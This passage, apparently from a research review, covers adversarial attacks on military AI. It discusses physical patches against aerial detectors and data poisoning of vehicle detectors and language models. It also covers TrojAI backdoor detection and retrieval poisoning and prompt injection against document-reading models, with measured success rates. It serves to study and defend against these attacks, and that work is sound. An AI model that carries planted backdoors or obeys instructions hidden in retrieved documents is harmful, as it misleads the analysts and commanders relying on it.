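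Zhang and colleagues give a slightly different account of the outdoor results. With the drone at about 100 feet, the patches made the software detect the Jeep as two separate objects, but this effect disappeared at greater heights. The two accounts are compatible because the team had intended the patches to create false detections and suppress real ones nearby, and splitting the Jeep in two did neither in the way they expected.

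The patches most likely failed because they were printed too small. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covered 30 cm, so it represented a square 48 m across. The printed version was 1.2 m across, about 40 times smaller. In a digital test, Hartnett and colleagues found that shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its original size eliminated its effect. Printed patches did produce false detections when photographed close up with a phone, so printing alone had not ruined them.

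RAND concluded that Red might need patches at least as large as a football field, which would be practical only for targets that rarely move. This conclusion applies best to satellite images and wide views. The size of a patch in a picture depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and a distant aircraft with a powerful lens can record as much detail as a cheap camera nearby. But distance also makes the viewing angle shallower. In RAND's example, an aircraft at 25,000 feet watches from about 250 km away. Its line of sight would be about 88 degrees from vertical, so it would see a roof patch almost edge-on, far beyond the 60 degrees at which APL's patches stopped working.

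RAND's argument about moving vehicles is weaker. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch fooled the detector in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames a second would still reveal the vehicle every 3.3 seconds on average. They state that this assumes the errors in different frames are unrelated. But the patch appears at nearly the same angle in consecutive frames, so a detector that misses the vehicle in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. The vehicle might stay hidden for a long time and then be visible for several frames in a row.

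The digital tests also suggest that RAND's patches were better at creating false detections than at hiding vehicles. The larger patch reduced the mAP of the detector trained on drone images to almost nothing, but that detector's average recall, which measures how well it finds real vehicles, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still found most of the vehicles but also reported many that did not exist. Hartnett and colleagues compare the patch to a decoy.

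The researchers built these attacks with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a free software library partly funded by DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. DARPA set up GARD to develop defences that would work against many kinds of attack, because most existing defences stopped only the attack they were designed for. The programme's main public results are testing resources: the toolbox, a platform called Armory for comparing attacks and defences under the same conditions, and a collection of photographs of printed patches in real scenes. These help developers measure a model's weaknesses, but they do not guarantee that the model will resist a new attack.

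### Radar, voices and several sensors at once

Radar is harder to fool with paint, because a radar picture depends on how objects reflect radio waves. RAND tested corner reflectors, cheap metal shapes that send a radar pulse straight back and show up as bright spots. A reflector a foot wide can appear as large on radar as an object of 500 square metres. RAND simulated the reflections and added them to radar pictures of ten types of military vehicle. With a reflector at the centre of each vehicle, the detector's mean average precision (mAP) fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Reflectors placed at random had no effect.

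After the team retrained the detector on pictures with reflectors, its score under attack recovered to 0.56. RAND concluded that reflectors are a poor way to hide, since they also draw attention to the spot. But Blue can retrain only after it learns what Red is doing and collects or simulates examples. RAND did not test larger reflectors, which might cover a whole scene, or transmitters that insert false echoes into a radar picture. It left transmitters to a separate, specialised study because they depend on different signals and knowledge, including highly accurate tracking of the radar. Transmitters could also deceive human analysts, so an attacker with one would have little reason to design signals that fool only the software.

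For intercepted communications, the team tested software that recognises who is speaking. It identified speakers of Mandarin Chinese correctly 82% of the time. Zhang and colleagues compared a known adversarial attack, which adds static too faint to hear, with three simple ways of degrading a recording:

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
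| Adversarial attack | 70% |
| Ordinary static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate by only 10% sharply reduced accuracy, though people could not hear the difference. The adversarial attack also failed when the team played it aloud and sent it by radio. This is RAND's clearest evidence that simple methods can work better, but the comparison was somewhat unfair because the attack's inventors had designed it to make software transcribe the wrong words, not to fool speaker recognition. The report also mentions FAKEBOB, a newer attack that targets speaker recognition and needs no inside knowledge of the model. It succeeded in 70–100% of tests over the air, though under quiet laboratory conditions.

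RAND's best-known advice is to combine different types of sensors, because a printed patch that fools a camera should have no effect on radar or intercepted communications. The team based its argument on a crash in Arizona rather than a test attack. In March 2018, an experimental Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the last 5.6 seconds before impact, the software changed its classification of her at least six times and discarded its record of her movement each time. Two of the three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly, so a simple majority vote would not have helped.

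Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fusion system should keep a continuous record of each object even when its label changes. The advice is sensible, but the crash involved no attacker and no military sensors. It shows that several sensors can fail together, which is also why shared sources weaken fusion, but it cannot be used to estimate how much harder fusion would make Red's task.

### Printed patterns since 2022

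More recent experiments have dealt with some of the problems that made RAND's patches fail, with mixed results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on car roofs and in strips on the ground around the cars. The strips worked best in digital images, where they reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 86%, but the roof patches worked best in real overhead pictures because they were more consistently visible to the camera. Adding simulated weather to the training did not necessarily help.

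Woo and Lee's roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 m, slightly smaller than RAND's largest, yet they report that it still worked after printing. They randomly varied size, rotation and brightness when making their patches. RAND used random resizing for only one patch and no other random changes, which may partly explain its failure. The detectors and filming conditions also differed, and Woo and Lee assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the detector.

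In a stricter test, Shrestha and colleagues limited their patches to the colours that a particular printer could produce, which they measured by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They also compared each patch with a control of the same size, because anything stuck to a roof can confuse a detector a little. Most of the patches' apparent success against object detectors came from the presence of an added object. The patches fooled each of the four detectors at most 2.6 percentage points more often than the controls did. Some models that label every pixel of an image were more vulnerable.

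Their test with printed patches found no clear effect, but it was too small to rule out the 12.1% success rate predicted in simulation, since the results were consistent with any rate up to 13.3%. Earlier outdoor tests also produced conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues cite a team that fooled an overhead detector with printed patches on and near cars, as well as RAND's much more negative result.

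*VFACamou* (2026) describes a method for making camouflage clothing meant to fool both drone cameras and human observers. The paper reports that the camouflage greatly reduced detection rates across eight detectors while still blending into its surroundings. If other groups confirm this, it would weaken the objection that people will notice bright, strange-looking patches.

The main change since 2022 is that researchers can now measure more of the effectiveness an attack loses when it moves from a digital image to a real roof. They have not yet shown that an attacker can reliably hide a military vehicle from an aircraft without knowing the aircraft's height, viewing angle and software.

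### Do these attacks matter in practice?

Zhang and colleagues at RAND argue that attacks meant to hide objects are less dangerous to the Pentagon than the academic literature implies, because they are difficult to carry out and older methods are often cheaper and more effective. For example, a net over a launcher requires no knowledge of the opponent's software and can also hide the launcher from a human analyst.

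This is a strong argument, but RAND directly compared adversarial methods with simple ones only for voices. Hartnett and colleagues write that a useful patch should outperform a printout of some other object or texture, but that they did not run this comparison because their patches had performed so badly. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), a summary for a Pentagon information centre, lists simple methods such as near-infrared light, reflectors and masking, but gives no test results. A launcher under a net also cannot easily drive or fire, a drawback that patches may avoid.

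In RAND's own black-box test, an attacker with no knowledge of the network still made it almost useless. If attacks transfer that well, the high knowledge requirements that RAND describes matter less. But the test used tiny pictures and let the attacker alter every pixel. In TNO's more realistic footage, patterns transferred poorly from one camera to another. Transfer would be easier if an armed force used a publicly available model with few changes, because an enemy could download the same model and practise on it.

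TNO's work also casts doubt on RAND's decision to set aside attacks through the network. RAND is right that an intruder could do more obvious damage, but the victim would notice it. A faint pattern in the video stream could hide vehicles for weeks while everything seemed to work. RAND acknowledges that an intruder could alter data subtly to keep its access. Whether these attacks can be set aside therefore depends on how likely such a break-in is, which neither study measured.

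The lack of work on decoys may be the largest gap. RAND's digital patches created many false detections, and false detections would take up the time of the analysts who check Blue's results. As in the launcher example, they would also make each report weaker evidence without hiding any real units. RAND notes that Blue could retrain its software on the false detections it collected. That would help against a repeated pattern, but each new pattern could waste more of the analysts' time before Blue adapted.

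Several sensors make Red's task harder, but Red could counter each one separately. It could put a net over the launcher to block the camera, place reflectors nearby to confuse the radar, and order the crew to stay off the radio. Only the measure aimed at the AI would need to be an adversarial attack, and perhaps none would. This supports RAND's view that simple methods deserve more attention but weakens its suggestion that sensor fusion would defeat the attacker.

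The outcome also depends on how quickly each side learns. RAND compares the contest to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept finding ways to jam the other's radar and the advantage went to whichever reacted faster. Once Blue discovers a patch, it can retrain its software against that pattern, and Red must design another. But Blue may take a long time to discover an attack that hides something, because a missed launcher leaves nothing on the screen for an analyst to question. RAND therefore recommends support teams to monitor the software for patterns of failure and recognise attacks quickly.

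## Laboratory experiments on poisoned and simulated training data

An enemy who can alter a model's training data can choose a pattern and train the model to respond to it, rather than having to paint a launcher with a pattern that fools a model someone else has already trained. The chosen pattern can be as plain as a red square, with none of the fine detail that a distant camera blurs away. Researchers have tested how much data an attacker must alter and whether a defender can detect the tampering.

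### How poisoned examples change a model

Suppose an enemy wants an image-recognition network to report its launchers as lorries whenever they have a red square on the roof. The enemy takes some training pictures of launchers, adds a red square to each and changes the label from "launcher" to "lorry". The developers don't notice, and train the network as usual.

Most of the launcher pictures are clean, and they keep teaching the network that this shape means "launcher". The poisoned pictures show the same shape with a different label. To get both groups right, the network has to use something that differs between them, which is the red square. In a simplified version of the calculation, a positive score means "lorry" and a negative score means "launcher":

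score = −3 + *w* × *t*

The −3 comes from the launcher's shape. *t* is 1 if the red square is present and 0 if it is absent, and *w* is the weight the network gives to the square. At first *w* is 0, so every launcher scores −3. Each poisoned picture raises *w*. Once *w* reaches 6, a launcher with the square scores +3, and the network labels it a lorry. A launcher without the square still scores −3.

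This also explains why ordinary tests don't reveal a backdoor. Developers usually hold back some pictures and count how many the finished network labels correctly. If none of those pictures contains a red square, *t* is always 0, and a network with a *w* of 6 gets the same results as one with a *w* of 0. In an example from APL, a model classifies a person as a teddy bear because the person is wearing a trigger pattern. A tester who didn't know about the pattern would have no reason to photograph anyone wearing it.

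*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers can make a trigger very selective. (Kristopher Reese managed the TrojAI programme, and is not the William Reese who devised the tank game.) The test team also put triggers on other kinds of object and left those labels correct, so the network learned to react only when the trigger appeared on the chosen kind. Some triggers worked only in one colour or one part of the picture, and others were filters that tinted the whole image. In models that locate objects, a trigger could delete the box around a real object, move it, or add a box where there was nothing. A backdoor could therefore make a model miss a launcher or detect one that isn't there.

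In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker alters the training examples but leaves every label correct, so checking the labels does not reveal the attack. An attacker with access to the trained model can edit its weights instead of poisoning the training data. Reese and colleagues cite a method that did this to language models using only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate was often nearly 100%.

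### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

Most research on poisoning has used civilian pictures and models that give one label to a whole image. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO (2025) tested models that locate and label military vehicles. They gathered 1,456 pictures from public internet sources, containing 2,438 vehicles labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or tanks.

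The researchers adapted an existing attack called BadDet. They placed a small, colourful square in the corner of some training pictures and relabelled the vehicles in those pictures as military trucks. They then trained two versions of the YOLO detector on this data, starting from models already trained on ordinary photographs. They counted the attack as successful when the detector labelled a vehicle as a truck in a picture containing the square. They also measured the F1 score on clean pictures, which falls when a detector misses vehicles or reports false ones. The ranges below cover squares from 10 to 50 pixels wide.

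| Detector | Training pictures poisoned | Attack success | F1 score on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack needed a large amount of poisoned data and damaged the detector so badly that developers would probably notice. It also may not have created a real backdoor. In many cases, the detectors mislabelled clean pictures as trucks at least as often as pictures with the square, so they may have just learned from the wrong labels that many things are trucks. Liezenga and colleagues consider this explanation more likely and describe poisoning attacks on object detectors as underdeveloped.

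They then built AutoDetect, a program that checks for poisoned pictures before training begins. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. The team trained the autoencoder on a large public collection of everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the average error in every 25-by-25-pixel area of a picture and takes the highest. It marks the picture as suspect if that error is unusually large compared with those in a small set of pictures known to be clean. For the military collection, this set contained only 99 pictures.

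The team measured the method's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned picture gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. AutoDetect scored 0.941 on the military pictures and 0.965 and 0.970 on two civilian collections. PAD, the best existing method that the team ran itself, scored 0.902 on the military pictures but only 0.633 on the largest civilian collection.

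These scores depend heavily on the size of the square. AutoDetect did best when the square was as large as the area it examined, and it barely detected squares 10 or 15 pixels wide. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares can poison a model effectively, although the 10-pixel square was the most successful in their results for YOLOv10 with 30% of the pictures poisoned, at 39%. The wrong labels may have caused much of that success too, so they could still be right, but an attacker would try small squares first.

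The evaluation also used equal numbers of clean and poisoned pictures, whereas a real collection might contain very few poisoned ones. If a checker caught 95% of poisoned pictures and wrongly marked 5% of clean ones, it would mark about 5,200 pictures in a collection of 100,000 that contained 250 poisoned ones. Only about 240 of the marked pictures would be poisoned. That many false alarms would make the checker a poor way to warn a commander, but developers could discard all 5,200 pictures. The loss would matter only where pictures are scarce, as they are for some enemy equipment. About a dozen poisoned pictures would remain, and the TNO team did not test whether a model trained on the cleaned collection would be safe.

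Most of the team's pictures show vehicles from the ground, not from the air. The squares were digital in both training and testing, so the results may not carry over to printed squares.

### Poisoning a language model with 250 documents

Poisoning 30% or 40% of a large training collection sounds impractical, and researchers used to assume that attackers could not poison even a small percentage of the enormous amounts of text that language models learn from. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

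The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. As is common practice, they gave each model an amount of text proportional to its size. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. Each poisoned document contained a passage of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random word fragments. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to write normally otherwise. They repeated each combination three times and trained 72 models.

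The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no extra protection. The simplified calculation helps explain this result, since the weight *w* changes only when the network processes a trigger. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution.

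The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In another, the team poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a trained model. The trigger then made the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples were needed for the attack to work.

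Souly and colleagues say that behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish might need more poison. They chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, but it is harmless compared with, say, leaving every launcher out of an intelligence summary. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the training companies do before release to make a model helpful and teach it to refuse dangerous requests. In the experiment with German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The largest model was also small by the standards of 2026.

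TNO and Souly and colleagues used similar numbers of poisoned examples, although their percentages differ widely. Twenty per cent of TNO's collection is only 291 pictures, and 40% is 582. If attacks on detectors, like those on language models, depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share, an attack that needed 40% of TNO's small collection might need only about 0.6% of a collection of 100,000 pictures, and developers would be much less likely to notice it. This remains a guess, because Souly and colleagues tested only language models and TNO did not vary the amount of clean data separately. An experiment with a fixed number of poisoned pictures in increasingly large collections could settle the question.

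An attacker also has to get the poisoned data into the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could alter up to 6.5% of the Wikipedia text that ends up in training data. Reese and colleagues describe another route, through large image datasets made up of links to files on many websites. When the registration of one of these websites lapses, an attacker can buy the domain and replace the images, and developers who download the dataset later receive the replacements. By contrast, an attack through documents that a model reads after training would not change its weights.

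### Searching for backdoors in finished models

A force that buys a model often doesn't see its training data, so it can't use a check like AutoDetect. TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020, tried to find backdoors in the model itself. The programme's test team, led by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half of them.

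The programme worked in rounds, each devoted to one task, such as labelling traffic signs or judging whether a review was favourable. At the start of a round, NIST gave the competing research teams a set of models and told them which had backdoors. The teams wrote detection software and sent it to NIST, which ran it offline on models the teams had never seen. For each model, the software had to estimate the probability of a backdoor.

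The teams arrived at two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works less well on large models, where a backdoor changes only a tiny fraction of the weights. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For a picture model, the software searches for a small pattern that makes the model give many different pictures the same wrong label. If it finds one that works suspiciously well, the model probably has a backdoor. Trigger inversion takes much more computing power but was arguably more successful.

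The best AUC scores for trigger inversion were high in most rounds:

| Task of the models | Best AUC in each round | Hidden test models per round |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling pictures | 0.86–0.93 | 100–288 |
| Locating objects in pictures | 0.93–0.96 | 144–185 |
| Classifying, searching and summarising text | 0.92–0.95 | 360–504 |
| Steering through a simple simulated maze | 1.00 | 238–296 |
| Recognising malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 120 |
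| Recognising malicious network traffic | 0.71 | 48 |
| General language model | 1.00 | 12 |

APL's 2021 figure for detection accuracy, little more than 20%, is now out of date and can't be compared directly with an AUC. Random guessing would be right half the time on an even mix of clean and backdoored models, so APL was probably measuring something harder than a yes-or-no answer. Still, the later results leave little doubt that software can find many backdoors of the kinds the programme planted.

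The perfect score for language models rests on only 12 models. One winning method, BAIT, searched for the hidden reply instead of the trigger. A model with the kind of backdoor BAIT detects has memorized a fixed sentence, so once the software supplies the first word, the model assigns unusually high probability to the rest. The method depends on there being a fixed sentence to find, and a backdoor that made a model omit launchers from its summaries would not have one.

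The round also included only strong backdoors, whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. An enemy might well accept a backdoor that works a third of the time, particularly if the enemy has many launchers to hide. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst result fell to about the level of guessing. In a similar test with models that answer questions about a text, scores fell by less than 0.05 in most cases, so weak backdoors are not always harder to find.

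False alarms were a problem throughout. A model that nobody has tampered with can still learn a misleading shortcut, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow, and the detectors often mistook these shortcuts for planted backdoors. Reese and colleagues call them "natural Trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them in the same way as planted ones. Whether someone planted the flaw hardly matters to a commander, but it matters to an investigator who wants to know if a supplier has been infiltrated.

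The teams could also practise on similar models with known answers, an advantage a buyer would lack. Their detectors often needed a lot of adjustment for a new kind of model. Some later methods needed little or no such practice, but Reese and colleagues still list this among the areas that need more work. They describe today's large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection obsolete, which seems at odds with their own perfect scores. The likely reason is that the programme tested models with at most 9 billion weights and fairly simple triggers, while newer attacks use abstract ideas or the course of a conversation as triggers.

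Researchers may be unable to remove a backdoor even after they find it. The teams tried retraining models, deleting parts of them and filtering their inputs, which reduced the danger but could not guarantee a clean model. These methods can also make a model that has no backdoor less accurate. In one earlier experiment that Reese and colleagues cite, training meant to make a language model safer sometimes taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better. Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including checks on where data and models come from. They also report that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in use outside the laboratory, though a working backdoor would be hard to detect.

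### Simulated training data and its gaps

Armed forces can avoid poisoned images from the internet by making their own, but a more pressing reason to do so is that real images are scarce. The shortage is especially serious for synthetic aperture radar, because a vehicle's radar image changes greatly with the angle. MSTAR, the best-known public collection of measured radar images, shows ten kinds of vehicle from almost every degree of a full circle. That takes around 360 images of each vehicle at a single height, and armed forces are unlikely to have such access to an enemy's newest launcher. A computer can calculate the same images from a three-dimensional model.

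In 2019, the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a collection for studying how well simulated radar pictures replace real ones. It pairs measured pictures of ten vehicles, including the T-72 and the American M1 tank, with simulated pictures of the same vehicles from the same angles. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), SAMPLE has 806 pairs for training, taken at 14 to 16 degrees above the horizontal, and 539 for testing, taken at 17 degrees.

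The pairs let researchers see where simulation and reality differ. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024), a study on making models trained on simulated radar pictures work on measured ones, found clear differences in the background. The simulation treats the ground as uniformly rough, while real ground reflects radar unevenly. The grainy speckle typical of radar pictures also differs in strength. A model trained on the simulated pictures may therefore learn ground details that are absent from real ones.

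In other ways SAMPLE makes the task too easy. Its makers used detailed records of the measured vehicles to make the simulated ones match. They also shifted the measured pictures so that each vehicle was in exactly the same position as in the simulated picture. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that this alignment requires knowing which vehicle is in the picture, which is what the software is supposed to identify. The collection also contains only one version of each vehicle. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) and the 2026 study repeat parts of this criticism in almost the same words, so the three are better counted as one judgement than as three independent ones.

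High scores on SAMPLE are weak evidence of how a model would perform in war. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) lists two small networks that correctly identified 100% of SAMPLE's measured pictures. But the networks had only ten vehicles to choose from, and SAMPLE covers only 70 of the 360 degrees around each one. A launcher in the field may face any direction and carry fuel drums, extra armour or a net that its three-dimensional model lacks.

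An enemy can exploit these gaps without altering the training data. It could add equipment that changes a vehicle's outline, or park on ground unlike any in the simulation, and see whether the other side stops reacting. If the simulation always shows launchers on the same sort of surface, the model may treat that surface as a feature of launchers, which would give the enemy a natural backdoor.

An enemy can also use simulated pictures, and the 2024 study of SAMPLE's vulnerability examined an attack prepared with these alone and used against measured pictures. In war the attacker would often be better placed than the defender, since it owns the launcher and can measure it from any angle. These experiments did not cover the risk that an intruder could change the three-dimensional model of a vehicle. Every picture made from that model would carry the change, and a checker like AutoDetect, which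 looks for small squares that don't belong in a scene, would probably miss it.

Simulated data is still useful, because a model trained on imperfect pictures of a new launcher is likely to do better than one trained on none. Developers can reduce the risk by varying the background, equipment and angle as widely as possible and by keeping all measured pictures for testing. Mixing simulators, as the 2025 study does, may also help if each has different faults.

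### Poisoning an enemy's data

One proposal is for the United States itself to poison the data used to train an enemy's military models. A backdoor planted years before a war could hide American vehicles from enemy drones at a critical moment. Even a rumour of poisoning might lead an enemy to distrust sound models, much as the recipients in the historical survey dismissed genuine secrets.

The law of armed conflict allows ruses such as decoys and false information, and corrupting a purely military dataset looks fairly similar. Poisoning public data is harder to defend. Civilian developers use the same data, so the damage could spread to self-driving cars or medical software, and the law forbids attacks that cannot be directed at a military target. Lawyers disagree about whether corrupting data counts as an "attack". The intended effect also matters. A model that overlooks American tanks poses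 no particular danger to anyone, but one that mistakes other things for tanks could lead the enemy to fire missiles at buses. In peacetime, U.S. law requires the president to approve a covert action and inform Congress, unless the operation counts as a traditional military activity.

The practical objections to poisoning an enemy's training data follow largely from the experiments. The United States would need to know what data the enemy uses, and the most valuable collections are probably secret and well guarded. It could not easily test whether the backdoor had taken hold, and further training on clean data might have weakened it by the time war came. A commander who relied on it would risk vehicles and crews on a trigger that might not work. The poisoned data could also end up in American and allied models, because their developers download many of the same public pictures and texts. The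 United States could warn them which examples to remove, but every warning would make the enemy more likely to find out, and an enemy who discovered the trigger could put it on its own vehicles.

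## Tests of language models that read intelligence documents

A language model can mislead an intelligence staff even if nobody has tampered with its training. Many systems look up documents each time someone asks a question, so an enemy can influence an answer with a page it posted only hours earlier. Researchers have measured how often such attacks succeed, but not on military intelligence reports. The closest tests come from cybersecurity, and the rest use civilian material such as product documents and news articles.

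### How a model answers from documents

Engineers call the technique retrieval-augmented generation. The software first cuts every document in its collection into passages. It turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages about similar things get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns the question into numbers too and looks for the passages that match it best. Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, describe the process roughly as follows:

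C = the *k* passages *d* with the highest sim(*q*, *d*)

*y* = LLM(*q* ⊕ C)

Here *q* is the question, and sim measures how closely a passage matches it. The software keeps the best *k* passages, for example five, and adds them to the question (⊕). The language model then writes the answer, *y*, from the combined text.

These formulas don't measure whether a passage is true, so a false passage that closely matches the question ranks above a true one that matches it loosely. An enemy can exploit this by planting false documents, which researchers call retrieval poisoning or knowledge poisoning. Attackers don't need to break into the database. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that they can publish a page and wait for the system's web crawler to collect it. An enemy can also use prompt injection, which hides instructions for the model in a document. Even without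 an enemy, a model may draw a confident conclusion that its documents don't support.

### How a rumour loses its label

In a hypothetical case, an anonymous social media account claims that two launchers reached a quarry on Tuesday night. The enemy runs the account, and the quarry is empty. An analyst saves the post in the staff's database under the heading "Unconfirmed, anonymous source". The software then splits the file into passages, separating the heading from the claim.

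On Wednesday an officer asks the model where launchers have moved that week. The software retrieves the claim without its heading, along with a genuine drone report of fresh tracks on the quarry road. The model writes: "Two launchers moved to the quarry on Tuesday night, and drone imagery shows fresh tracks on the access road." An officer could trace both halves of this sentence to a document in the database. But the first half states a rumour as fact, and gravel lorries made the tracks.

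Bayes' rule shows how much the missing label matters. If the chance of a launcher at the quarry was 0.30 before the post, and such posts are twice as likely to appear when there is a launcher as when there isn't, the post raises the chance to 0.46, ignoring the tracks. An officer who mistakes the summary for a report from the reliable sensor in the earlier example, which multiplies the odds by 18, will put the chance at 0.89. If the staff save the summary in the same database, the next search may retrieve both the summary and the post. An officer who counts them as two sensor reports will put the chance at 0.99.

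### Planted documents

Zou and colleagues published the best-known form of retrieval poisoning, PoisonedRAG, in 2025. According to *TRIS* (2026), a paper on defences against such attacks, each planted document has two parts. One part gets the software to retrieve the document, most simply by repeating the question the attacker expects. The other part leads the model to the false answer. With five planted documents per question, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

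A test on a security task produced a much weaker effect. In *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a system that classifies network traffic as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack. For each decision, a small language model consulted five similar examples from a collection of 2,000. The researchers poisoned the collection by adding descriptions of attacks labelled as harmless. Their defence lowered the ranking of examples whose content didn't fit their label. They measured performance by the F1 score, as TNO did for its vehicle detectors.

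| Poisoned examples, relative to the size of the collection | F1 score without the defence | F1 score with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

The defended system did no better than the undefended one at poisoning rates of 5% and above. Apurba and colleagues report that their defence "recovers" 57% of normal performance at 30% poisoning, but by the same measure the system with no defence keeps 62%. They acknowledge that moving suspicious examples down the list can also push out useful ones. The system was also poor to begin with. The language model scored 0.270, while an older type of classifier scored 0.678 on the same traffic.

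One or two poisoned examples in the collection made no difference, which seems to contradict PoisonedRAG. The results probably differ because PoisonedRAG aims all its documents at one question, so five of them can fill all five places in the list. Apurba and colleagues did not aim their examples at a particular question, so one or two may never have reached the model or may have been outnumbered by clean ones. An enemy who wants to hide one launcher unit would probably aim at the few questions about it.

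Jia and colleagues tried a defence that judges a document by where it comes from instead of what it contains. They worked with cyber threat intelligence, reports about hackers and their methods, which attackers can fake by copying the usual style. Their scoring method, AuthRank, is based on PageRank, which Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. A language model compares pairs of documents, and a later document counts as citing an earlier one if it continues the same discussion. Each document passes 85% of its score to those it cites, so a document with a score of 0.2 that cites two others equally gives each of them 0.085. The researchers then adjust the scores for each document's age and its author's record. The software retrieves twice as many passages as it needs and keeps the half with the highest scores.

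The method improved the model's accuracy by about 10–15% on a standard set of poisoned questions. The researchers also asked five questions about four hacker groups. For four of the questions, the best genuine source scored between 0.85 and 0.94, the best planted one scored no more than 0.33, and the model answered correctly. For the fifth question, the software retrieved only planted documents, and the model gave no answer. That was probably the best available outcome, but five questions are too few to show how reliable the method is.

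Jia and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the scoring. An attacker who knew about it could plant a false report and several follow-ups that build on it, each of which would raise the first report's score. Honest journalists could also raise a false report's score by rewriting it, so the method may reward circular reporting. Jia and colleagues also point out that little information exists about a new threat, so the model is more likely to read planted documents about it. Planted documents about a newly arrived launcher would have the same advantage.

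### Hidden instructions

Summarising long government reports is the tested task that most resembles an intelligence staff's work. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for comparing prompt injection attacks and defences, includes it, and the results for two of the defences show what protection can cost:

| | No defence | A defence that kept summaries intact | A defence that stopped every attack |
|---|---|---|---|
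| Success of "Combined" attack | 89% | 3% | 0% |
| Success of "Direct" attack | 85% | 25% | 0% |
| Success of "Strategy" attack | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Summary quality score with no attack | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.02 |

One defence stopped every attack but made the summaries almost worthless. Another kept the summaries' quality and cut the strongest attack's success rate to 11% on government reports, but only to 68% on news articles. Without a defence, summaries under the two weaker attacks kept more than half of their usual quality score on average, so a reader might not notice anything wrong.

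Attack success rates vary widely between tests. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions hidden in industrial documents succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials. Instructions to falsify information worked best, with success rates from 74% for purchasing to 97% for predicting when machines need maintenance. *INFUSE* (2026) tested agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps. The attacks compromised 19.6% of runs as judged by another language model, or 15.4% by fixed rules. No model openly refused more than 1% of the time. The tests used different tasks and definitions of success, so the gap between 65% and 20% does not show that agents are safer.

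The number of documents a model reads at once may explain part of the variation. Apurba and colleagues added instructions, such as a false claim of administrator authority, to one of the examples their system retrieved. When the model read only that example, the attack changed its verdict in 35–55% of cases, depending on the wording. When the model also read four clean examples, the rate fell to 0.6–2.4%. Their defence works by moving an example below others, so it could not help when there was only one. With five examples, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. The false claim of authority lowered the F1 score from 0.270 to 0.240, and the defence lowered it further to 0.161.

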